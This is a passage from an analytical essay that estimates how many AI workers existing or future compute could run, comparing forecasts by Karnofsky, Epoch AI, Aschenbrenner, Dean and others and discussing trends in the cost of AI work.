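|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP | × 33,000 |
| Compute to run one copy | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | ÷ 10 |
| Time on the hardware | 115 days | 1 year | ÷ 3.2 |
| Copies | 300,000 | 300 million | × 1,000 |

Training compute grows 33,000-fold while the compute needed to run a copy grows only tenfold, which is impossible under the Chinchilla rule. Under that rule, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would produce a model with about 90 trillion parameters. At ten tokens per second, one copy would need 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 18 times Karnofsky's figure, and the training hardware would run about 17 million copies.

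Karnofsky took the inputs from Cotra's brain-based report, in which a long horizon length can greatly increase the compute needed to train a model without increasing the compute needed to run it. For a language model running at ten tokens per second, Karnofsky's numbers correspond to 5 trillion parameters and 33 quadrillion training tokens. That is over 60 times Epoch AI's estimate of all the text on the indexed web, so nearly all of the training data would have to come from the model's own practice.

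The estimate of the compute needed to run each copy is also low. Karnofsky used a tenth of Cotra's central estimate for the brain, and using the central estimate would reduce the number of copies from 300 million to 30 million. Karnofsky replies that Cotra's central estimates for training are higher too, so using central estimates throughout would increase the number of copies, although human-level AI would then arrive later.

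A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP is also five times the largest that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030, which is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Finishing the 10³⁰ FLOP run in nine months would take about 90 sites like Amazon's at New Carlisle, at a cost of over $3 trillion. For a nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Davidson's method gives about 10 million copies. If human-level AI comes from a run of that size, this estimate seems a better guide than Karnofsky's figure to how many copies a lab might have this decade.

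### Flat running costs and "millions of instances"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic about running costs in *Situational Awareness* (2024). When he wrote it, OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 than it had for GPT-3 at release, even though GPT-4 was much stronger. He concluded that better algorithms had roughly offset the extra cost of running larger models, and assumed this would continue. On that assumption, labs could run many millions of copies, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, and soon afterwards run them at more than ten times human speed.

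This assumption matters a great deal over several generations of models. If compute per token stays flat, the number of copies grows in proportion to training compute rather than its square root. A training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would then allow 3 billion copies instead of 30 million. But prices are imperfect evidence for the assumption, because they also fall when chips get cheaper or when a lab accepts a lower profit, and neither lets a given cluster run more copies.

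Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar claim in less detail in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He repeats a definition of powerful AI from a 2024 essay, which says that the resources used to train the model could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027. To convey the danger, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

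Running each copy faster means the same hardware can run fewer copies, because r is in the denominator of the formula. Aschenbrenner put human thought at 100 tokens a minute, or about 1.7 per second. Two million copies at ten times that speed would generate 33 million tokens per second, 11 times as many as GPT-4's training hardware could by Davidson's estimate. With Chinchilla scaling and a training run of the same length, a cluster that could do this would correspond to about 120 times GPT-4's training compute, or nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, the largest runs will reach that size around the beginning of 2027. They would not reach the size needed for two million copies at a hundred times human speed until about 2030. Amodei's date is therefore reasonable only for the low end of the speed range.

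### Compute overhang

Forecasters call this situation a compute overhang. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) uses a definition from the research group AI Impacts, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone has written the software for them. Others use the term for hardware that would accumulate during a pause in training.

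devrandom starts from the speed of actual chips instead of counting operations. A single H100 running Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3 could write about 2,000 tokens per second in total, and Meta had trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 such chips. At 40 tokens per second for each copy:

24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies

Meta was also training a model with 405 billion parameters, and the same cluster would run only about a sixth as many copies of it. Still, the estimate is a useful check because it does not depend on a theoretical operation count. It also shows that chips are less efficient at running a model than at training one. Writing 2,000 tokens per second with the smaller model takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 14% of the H100's rated speed. If training achieves a third of rated speed, the formula overstates the number of copies by a factor of about 2.4.

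*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, an essay by a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argues that even if a small training run leaves a lab with few chips for copies, the lab has plenty of room to acquire more, because the run uses only a small share of the world's compute. The essay assumes that the world would want to run human-level AI on at least a quarter of its AI chips, or 10²¹ FLOP/s at the time of writing. Even running the largest model they could train in a year, those chips would produce about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each. They could run more copies of a smaller model. The author concedes that a quarter may be too high, since many chips have too little memory to run a large model efficiently.

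This reply changes the premise, however. A lab can reuse its training cluster without a new transaction, but to get other people's chips it needs money and owners who are willing to sell or rent. A government might also forbid a lab to run such a model on machines outside its control.

### How newer training methods affect the ratio

Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla rule closely. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, or over 200 per parameter. For a fixed amount of training compute, using ten times as many tokens per parameter means training a model about a third the size on about three times as much data. The same hardware can then run about three times as many copies. The smaller model will be somewhat weaker than the Chinchilla-sized one, so the developer must spend more on training to reach the same ability, but that spending also adds hardware that can later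 run copies.

Mixture-of-experts models hold many groups of parameters but use only a few of them for each token. This doesn't change the ratio, because training and running both use only the active parameters, but it makes estimates for particular models uncertain. According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 has about 1.76 trillion parameters. If a tenth of them were active at a time, the hardware in Davidson's example could run about 860,000 copies, and mistakenly counting all the parameters as active would give a tenth of that number.

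In reinforcement learning, a model with N parameters first generates attempts at a task, which takes 2N operations per token, and then learns from them, which takes 6N. If the developer trains on every attempt, each token takes 8N operations, and the same compute could later generate four tokens for each one generated in training. If the developer discards most attempts, the ratio falls towards one.

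A lower ratio does not mean that the hardware can run fewer copies. Their number depends on the speed of the hardware, the size of the model and the pace of each copy:

copies = hardware speed ÷ (2N × r)

The earlier formula used training data only to infer the hardware's speed. If anything, reinforcement learning strengthens the premise that training hardware can run many copies of a model, because a cluster that spends much of its time generating attempts is already running a very large number of them.

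Models trained this way do tend to reason at length before they answer, so a copy may need far more than ten tokens per second to keep up with a person. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* argues that early human-level performance will probably depend on such extra work. If the world can write 23 million tokens per second, and far fewer than 23 million people do AI research, then AI would outproduce those researchers well before each token was worth a second of a researcher's thought. Until then, a model could make up for weaker thinking by writing more, trying many solutions and dividing tasks among copies. The first system to match a professional might therefore use the output of hundreds of ordinary copies, in which case there would be hundreds of times fewer AI workers than copies.

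### Memory

Efficiency is low in devrandom's example because a model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must read the active parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If a 70-billion-parameter model takes up one byte per parameter, the chip can read all of them 48 times a second, so one conversation gets at most 48 tokens per second, even though the chip's arithmetic units could handle 14,000 tokens per second.

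Training avoids this bottleneck because the whole text is known in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. Reading a prompt works the same way, so an agent that mostly reads documents uses the hardware more efficiently than one that mostly writes.

When a model is writing, a chip can produce more tokens per second by serving many conversations together, because it reads the parameters once to write the next token of each. At 48 tokens per second each, about 40 conversations would bring the total close to devrandom's 2,000. But the chip must also keep each conversation's context in memory and read it separately. Long tasks have long contexts, so fewer of them fit on a chip.

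Mixture-of-experts models increase the demand for memory further, because different conversations need different experts and the hardware has to hold all the parameters even though each token uses few of them. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that the available inference hardware determines how large a model a lab can serve at a reasonable speed and price. A lab without suitable hardware might have to ration a large model by raising prices or limiting use. A cluster that can train a model could therefore be poorly suited to running it, at least until newer machines arrive.

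Developers can fit more copies on the same hardware by storing parameters with fewer bits than they used in training, which reduces the memory the model needs. They can also train a smaller model to imitate the large one, but its copies count as human-level AI only if it keeps the abilities that made the original human-level.

### Whether the chips would be free

The formula gives the number of copies a lab could run if it devoted the whole training cluster to them. In practice, labs start on the next model as soon as one is finished. A lab that stopped developing new models would risk falling behind its rivals, particularly if several of them were close to building human-level AI.

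But labs also have chips that already run models for customers. Epoch AI has calculated that a lab that can trade training compute against inference compute does best to use similar amounts for each. A lab that divided its chips this way could keep training and still run about as many copies on its inference chips as its training chips could run. If it stopped training, it could run twice as many. Anthropic used less than half its compute for inference in 2025, so its first wave of copies would be smaller than an even split suggests.

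Existing customers would also have to give up some of that capacity. They would probably lose it if a human-level model earned more per chip than the products they were using, although contracts might slow the change. Using the copies to develop the lab's next model creates less conflict, since that is what the training cluster is for, but the copies would still compete for chips with the experiments they proposed.

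### Barak's doubts

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak questioned the common assumption that anyone can copy AI software without limit. Large models already needed dozens of chips just to store their parameters, Barak wrote, and future ones would need more. Barak guessed that human-level AI might take 10 to 100 trillion parameters. A model 100 times as large also needs about 100 times as much data, so it costs 10,000 times as much to train. Barak estimated that, at the prices of the time, training would cost $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion.

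Running costs also looked discouraging. A person speaks about 200 tokens a minute, or roughly 10,000 an hour, and Barak estimated that a model with X trillion parameters could produce that much for about $X. But a worker also has to think before speaking, and a reliable system might need to choose the best of 10 to 100 attempts. This raised the estimate to $10X to $100X an hour. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, an hour's work would cost $100 to $1,000.

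The point about storage is weaker than it looks, because copies can share one stored set of parameters. Dozens of chips might hold a single model and serve hundreds of conversations from it. The steep cost of training also supports the overhang argument. If training costs grow with the square of a model's size and running costs only in proportion to it, a larger model's training budget could run more copies of it. By Barak's own figures, the $50 billion that trained the 10-trillion-parameter model would pay for 50 million to 500 million hours of its work, enough to run 6,000 to 57,000 copies around the clock for a year.

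Those numbers are far below Karnofsky's but would still be large compared with the research staff of any lab. Barak's estimate does cast doubt on whether anyone would want the copies at $100 to $1,000 an hour, but that depends on prices, which have changed greatly since 2022.

### Putting the copies to work

Another objection to Karnofsky's scenario is that no organisation could use hundreds of millions of new workers at short notice. A manager who suddenly received a million employees would have no job descriptions for them and no way to supervise them. Much of what the new workers invented would need prototypes, clinical trials, regulatory approval and a sales force before it earned anything. Rivals might have similar models within a year or two, and a government that saw the technology as a matter of national survival might take the hardware for military work.

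Preparation would reduce some of these problems. Companies are already adopting models that fall short of human level, which gives managers time to learn how to organise them. Copies could also supervise other copies. devrandom points out that a developer could train one copy in a new skill and then update all the others at once, which no human organisation can do. Commenters on devrandom's post objected that a million identical workers might also share the same blind spots.

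Physical work is a harder limit, since a model on a server cannot carry out a laboratory experiment. In the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*, Davidson suggests that a million AI experts in chip manufacturing could instruct people with much less experience as they worked. A company could then expand its laboratories quickly, because it would no longer need to find experts to staff them. Davidson accepts that regulation and slow-changing habits could prevent this. In that case, there would be no useful work for many of the copies, and a shortage of chips would contribute little to the delay.

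## How many AI workers existing hardware could run

Copies differ in how fast they write and in how many tokens they need for a task, so a count of copies does not show how much work a lab's hardware could do. To get a number comparable with a human workforce, forecasters divide one quantity of tokens by another:

AI workers = tokens the hardware can write per day ÷ tokens that match one person's working day

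Analysts can estimate the first quantity from a company's chips or its customers' usage. The second is much harder to estimate because it depends on the model and the task.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI and its model GPT-5. It estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100e and used about 44% of them for inference, or 480,000 H100e. At full rated speed, those chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that inference achieves 5% to 30% of that, which leaves roughly 10²⁵. It guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations:

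10²⁵ ÷ (1 to 6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day

Epoch AI checked this estimate against usage. ChatGPT was handling around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus another 25% for software developers who pay for direct access to the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or over 30 trillion a day, so Epoch's figure is at least the right order of magnitude.

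Epoch AI then converted tokens into working days in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI estimated at 380 words a minute, or about 180,000 words (240,000 tokens) in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. This method treats a GPT-5 token as worth as much as a token of human thought.

The second conversion avoids that assumption by counting the tokens GPT-5 uses to finish a task. On METR's software tasks, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

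Epoch AI combined the two conversions into a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a 750-fold range. Uncertainty about the number of chips contributes little to that range, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total compute between 800,000 and 1.4 million H100e. The share of rated speed and the operations per token are each uncertain by a factor of six. If these three errors are independent, together they make the supply of tokens uncertain by a factor of about 13. The number of tokens in a working day must then be uncertain by a factor of over 400 to produce the full range, and so accounts for roughly 85% of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

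Measuring how many tokens models use on many kinds of professional work would therefore narrow the estimate far more than better data on OpenAI's data centres, which would hardly help. Token use probably differs a good deal between occupations. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, but may need a million to fix a difficult bug.

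Even the low end of the interval, 400,000 AI workers, is 40 times the combined staff of the frontier labs, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000. If a model could do those people's jobs using as much compute as GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 hardware would have been enough to multiply its research staff many times over. The interval is too wide to settle the question for the wider economy. OpenAI's AI workforce could have been a fifth the size of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million employees, or well over a hundred times its size.

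### Why the brain gives a lower number

An older approach divides the fleet's computing power by a brain's. At Cotra's central guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day:

10²⁵ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 116,000 workers

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 60 to 70 times as many.

The two methods give different estimates of how much computation a day's work takes. Epoch AI's median implies about 2.7 million tokens per working day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, GPT-5 would need between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 50 to 300 times less than the brain-based estimate. Part of the gap arises because the brain calculation assumes each worker thinks for 24 hours a day. Assuming eight hours would raise the number of workers to about 350,000. The estimate for the brain is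 also very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would give over a million workers, even with 24-hour days.

For tasks GPT-5 can already do, the token method is clearly better, because it uses the computation the model needs. The brain figure is more useful as a warning about tasks GPT-5 cannot do, since a model that could take over a whole profession might be much larger or have to reason for much longer. If it needed as much computation as Cotra's estimate for the brain, OpenAI's 2025 inference chips would have supported at most a few hundred thousand workers.

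### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Both companies now have several times as much compute, and the estimate is easier to update when expressed as two rates. Generating 19 trillion tokens a day on 480,000 H100e works out to about 40 million tokens per H100e per day. If one person's working day is equivalent to 2.7 million tokens, one H100e does the work of about 15 people. Epoch AI's interval corresponds to a range from slightly less than one worker per H100e to about 600.

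At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research. Anthropic's inference share was below half, and 40% is a reasonable guess.

For 2026, the best evidence is what the companies pay. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute during the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. In August 2025, long contracts cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. At $1.50, one H100e costs $13,140 a year:

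OpenAI, 2026 average: $50 billion ÷ $13,140 ≈ 3.8 million H100e

Anthropic, third quarter: $40 billion ÷ $13,140 ≈ 3.0 million H100e

Other evidence points to similar numbers. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadrupled again, it would average about 3.8 million H100e over 2026 and reach 7 million by the end of the year. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that an OpenAI memo predicted Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would be 2.6 to 3.5 million H100e at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 chips. However, OpenAI had an incentive to understate Anthropic's compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each company. Rents also rose by about 30% in 2026. If the companies paid $1.95 per H100e-hour, both results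 would be about a quarter lower.

| | Total H100e | Inference share | Inference H100e | Tokens per day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | 1.1 million | 44% | 480,000 | 19 trillion | 7 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 50% | 870,000 | 34 trillion | 13 million |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | 40% | 480,000 | 19 trillion | 7 million |
| OpenAI, 2026 average | 3.8 million | 50% | 1.9 million | 75 trillion | 28 million |
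| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 3.0 million | 40% | 1.2 million | 48 trillion | 18 million |

Together, the two companies' inference chips could have run about 45 million AI workers in 2026. If the proportional uncertainty is the same as in Epoch AI's original estimate, the 90% interval is 2.6 million to 1.9 billion.

The update also assumes that each token takes as much compute to produce as it did with GPT-5, and that a job takes as many tokens. A newer model with three times as many active parameters would cut the number of AI workers to a third, other things equal. If that model also needed only a third as many tokens for the same job, the number would return to the original estimate. Labs don't publish active parameter counts or tokens needed per job for their best models.

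### Why other counts differ

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, arrived at 2 million to 200 million AI researchers for OpenAI alone. The paper's authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They adopted Epoch AI's method, with a supply of 10¹³ tokens a day and a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours:

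10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 20 million researchers

They then allowed for a tenfold error in either direction. They assume about half as many tokens as Epoch AI, but their central figure is higher than Epoch AI's 7 million because they assume that a working day takes far fewer tokens. That assumption may make their figure too high, because the benchmark limits how long a model may run, and a model that runs for eight hours does not necessarily produce what a good researcher would in the same time. Their assumption of 10¹³ tokens a day pushes the figure down. It is low for a paper published in September 2026, when OpenAI had several times the hardware behind Epoch AI's 19 trillion.

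Chan and colleagues state that all such numbers hold only if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. They also doubt that 20 million researchers would advance AI in proportion to their number, because many would duplicate one another's work and some problems have to be solved in sequence.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a much lower estimate of 6.8 million AI workers on all the world's AI chips in early 2026. It treats those chips as equivalent to 6 million Nvidia H200s, assigns 60% to inference, and assumes that a server with eight H200s generates 1,500 tokens per second after allowing for spare capacity. Each worker gets 100 tokens per second, so a server supports 15 workers.

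A rate of 100 tokens per second comes to 2.9 million tokens over an eight-hour day, almost the same as the 2.7 million implied by Epoch AI's median. The two estimates differ mainly because the blog assumes that each worker uses its share of the server for 40 hours a week and that the share sits idle for the other 128. If other AI workers used those idle hours, the same chips could support 28 million workers. Much of the remaining gap comes from the blog's lower estimate of output per chip.

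Shiller (2026) forecasts the number of digital minds rather than the amount of work AI could do. The report, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, projects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050. These are AI systems with enough person-like traits, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, that people might think they deserve moral consideration. If one model on one cluster provided a hundred people with virtual friends, Shiller would count a hundred minds.

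Such a mind may do very little work. If a virtual friend wrote 20,000 tokens a day, the 19 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's estimate would be enough for 950 million virtual friends. The same tokens amount to only 7 million working days. Shiller expects companions, personal secretaries and game characters to make up most of the total in the median case.

Shiller also estimates the supply of chips separately from demand and concludes that compute is unlikely to be the hard limit on the number of digital minds. This supports the argument for fast deployment less than it seems to, because demand for AI companions is limited by how many people want one, and each companion needs little hardware. Demand for AI office workers has no such limit, as Shiller acknowledges, and each worker would keep its share of a chip busy all day.

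### Fewer but faster copies

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading lab could run about a million copies of a superhuman model at 50 times the speed of human thought, using only 6% of its compute. A more detailed table in the supplement lists 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens per second, in the last quarter of 2027.

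One of these copies, writing 430 tokens per second around the clock, would produce 37 million tokens a day. At Epoch AI's median conversion, that is about 14 working days of output, so each copy counts as about 14 workers. All 600,000 copies would write 22 trillion tokens a day, close to Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2025, and would count as about 8 million workers, although Dean expects each token to come from a far more capable model.

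Dean worked from memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. The calculation imagines a specialised inference chip that the lab would design for 2027, with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200. A thousand of these chips, running a model with 10 trillion parameters, could be set up in two extreme ways:

| | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
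| Many copies | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

In the first arrangement, each chip holds the whole model and runs 440 copies at once. In the second, ten chips share one model and run only ten copies. Each copy is 30 times faster, but the lab gets about a fifteenth of the total output. The second arrangement can still be better for work whose steps must be done in order, since a thousand fast researchers may finish a long proof or debugging session that 440,000 slow ones cannot divide among themselves.

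The forecast's figures for 2026 have held up well. Dean expected the leading lab to use an average of 4 million H100e during the year, and OpenAI's planned spending implies about 3.8 million. The forecast put that lab's compute costs at $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another, both below OpenAI's $50 billion. It projected revenue of $45 billion for the year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $46 billion. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then.

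The accuracy of the 2026 spending figures supports the forecast of chips and money, but it isn't evidence for two other assumptions behind the million fast copies. The lab would have to design the specialised chip and obtain 10,000 units by late 2027. Dean also assumes that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming much more capable, because AI researchers discover better algorithms. If the model stayed at 10 trillion parameters, the same chips would run far fewer copies at that speed.

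Dean thought that a lab with automated researchers would spend 35% of its compute on their experiments and only 6% on running the researchers, because adding more of them would leave too little hardware to test their ideas. A lab might therefore choose to run far fewer AI workers than its chips allow.

### What the count leaves out

OpenAI's 7 million AI workers in 2025 could not have replaced 7 million employees, because nearly every job includes tasks GPT-5 could not do. Suppose a model can do 60% of the work in some profession and people must still do the other 40%. Even with unlimited AI workers, each professional could then complete at most two and a half times as much work. After that, more chips would not raise output until the model could do more of the job.

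Failed attempts also use tokens, so a model that succeeds on half of its attempts at a long task uses twice the tokens of a single attempt for each success. When a computer can't check the results, a person has to work out which attempts succeeded. If one person could review the output of ten AI workers, OpenAI's 28 million AI workers would need 2.8 million reviewers, and the supply of reviewers could easily become what limits how many AI workers can be used.

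The daily total also assumes that work arrives evenly, day and night. Document processing can often be left to run overnight, but customers who phone need an immediate answer. If all the work had to be done within the same eight hours, OpenAI's chips could generate only a third of their daily tokens, and the estimate would fall from 28 million to about 9 million. The drop would be smaller for companies with customers in many time zones.

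An AI agent that writes tokens quickly doesn't always work quickly. 01.me cites research in which AI agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people to complete tasks in ordinary desktop software, and each step took longer as the task went on. An agent that has to click through menus or wait for a program to load may finish no sooner than a person.

Finally, identical copies share blind spots, which makes each additional copy less useful. Suppose many copies each estimate the cost of a project, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging their answers reduces the random part of the error but leaves the shared part, so a million copies would be no more accurate than five people of the same ability whose errors were independent. Shared errors matter less when copies do separate, routine jobs, although a misread tax rule could appear in every return they prepare. Chan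 and colleagues raise the related concern that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace an exceptional one.

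## What a unit of AI work costs and how fast that is changing

A lab could have the hardware to run millions of AI workers and still find few customers, because most employers will pay for AI work only if it costs less than a person's. Some published figures show the cost of AI falling sharply, while others show it flat or rising. Much of this apparent conflict comes from mixing up the price per token, the cost per completed task, and the cost of using the most capable models.

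Price per token is what a company charges for each unit of text its model reads or writes. Cost per completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

The frontier cost of AI work is the cost of running the best available model on the hardest work it can do. This cost can rise while token prices fall, because the best models often use many more tokens. A human-level model's first customers would pay the frontier cost, since the model would be the best available when it launched. How soon everyone else could afford it depends on how fast the cost of a fixed level of ability falls.

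Price per token is a poor measure of what a unit of AI work costs and of how fast that cost is changing. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into market tiers and found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which are annual falls of 47% and 36%. But an economy model sold in 2026 is much better than one sold in 2024, so a buyer's gain is larger than the fall in price.

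### The price of a fixed level of performance

To measure that gain, Epoch AI chose a benchmark score, found the cheapest model that could match or beat it at each date, and fitted an exponential trend to the prices. GPT-4 scored 33% on the science test GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, scored 53% and cost $0.12. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and various scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

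The highest rates are the least reliable because they all come from trends that begin after January 2024, some of which cover very short periods. For example, the trend for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions comes from four models released within eight months. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last. Developers may also have trained models on material close to the benchmarks, in which case the scores would overstate how useful the models are.

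The study left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, because their token prices are misleading: a model with a lower price per token can cost more per answer. Epoch AI also checked the cost of running whole benchmarks for six of its trends. In the trend with the largest discrepancy, the cost of a run fell 200-fold per year, while the price per token fell 400-fold.

A newer Epoch AI study includes reasoning models and counts the cost of each answer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of achieving a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Costs fall 75-fold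 a year just after a model first reaches a score, but the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline, using an index that combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with estimates of each model's ability. At constant quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The measured fall is only 10% if the index follows each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, because most of the improvement comes when customers switch to a newer model.

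Part of the difference is probably that Zhu covers the whole market, including many models that are poor value, while Epoch AI follows only the cheapest model at each level. Epoch AI's approach is more relevant here because an employer choosing between an AI and a person can pick the cheapest suitable model. But Zhu's audit is a good reason to distrust any precise rate. Excluding benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, yet it changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points.

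### Cheaper chips, better algorithms and thinner margins

A price can fall because chips improve, because a model needs less computation, or because the seller accepts less profit. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, then fitted:

log(cost of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

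Among models that offered the best value when they were released, the cost of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on science and mathematics questions. The rate for software tasks looked similar, but that estimate is based on only 21 data points, too few to rule out the possibility that the cost did not fall at all.

They then looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of using these models close to the cost of the hardware, so changes in profit margins matter less. After dividing the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms.

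Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, a gain of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 3-fold gain from algorithms gives 4.5-fold a year. To reach the observed 5-fold to 10-fold, competition and other changes would have to contribute a further factor of 1.1 to 2.2. This division is rough because the estimates come from different periods and measure hardware differently.

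Only the gain from algorithms lets a lab run more copies on the chips it already has, so the 3-fold figure is a better guide to that increase than the 13-fold fall in price.

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr also objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may reflect a subsidy. Epoch AI's earlier study found no clear evidence that lower margins explained the declines, but it did not model margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium when they first reach a level of performance and lose it as competitors catch up. If so, some of the rapid early decline in prices comes from shrinking profits.

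### Why the first human-level work could be expensive

Buyers have used much of the saving to get better answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark, regardless of score, stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, average costs were roughly constant, but some models cost thousands of dollars to test. Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

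The first model to match a professional might have to reason for so long, or try so many solutions, that each AI worker would require the output of hundreds of ordinary copies. This is the main objection to the argument that a lab could run millions of copies.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that if using more compute for inference can make AI more capable, labs may first get a small number of very capable AIs instead of tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents. By the time human-level AI became abundant, labs might also have a scarce supply of considerably more capable AI. Greenblatt acknowledged that rising efficiency could make the period of scarcity short.

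The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if labs reach human level mainly through more inference, the first human-level system could cost more to run than a person earns. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but pays for inference again with each task. Ord also concluded that labs could run fewer copies of such a system. For example, if each AI worker needed 100 times as many tokens as the earlier estimates assume, OpenAI and Anthropic could have run 450,000 AI workers in 2026 instead of 45 million.

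OpenAI's early results on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles that most people find easy, show how large the premium can be. Gundlach and colleagues cite a reported cost of $3,000 for the o3 model's breakthrough score in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later estimated that o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle when it scored 88%. François Chollet, who created the test, had found that people would solve the puzzles for about $5 each, so o3 cost roughly 900 times as much as a person.

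A year later, the foundation measured a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of the earlier cost. The objection was right about the initial price, but the premium nearly disappeared within a year. A person still cost less than half as much as the model.

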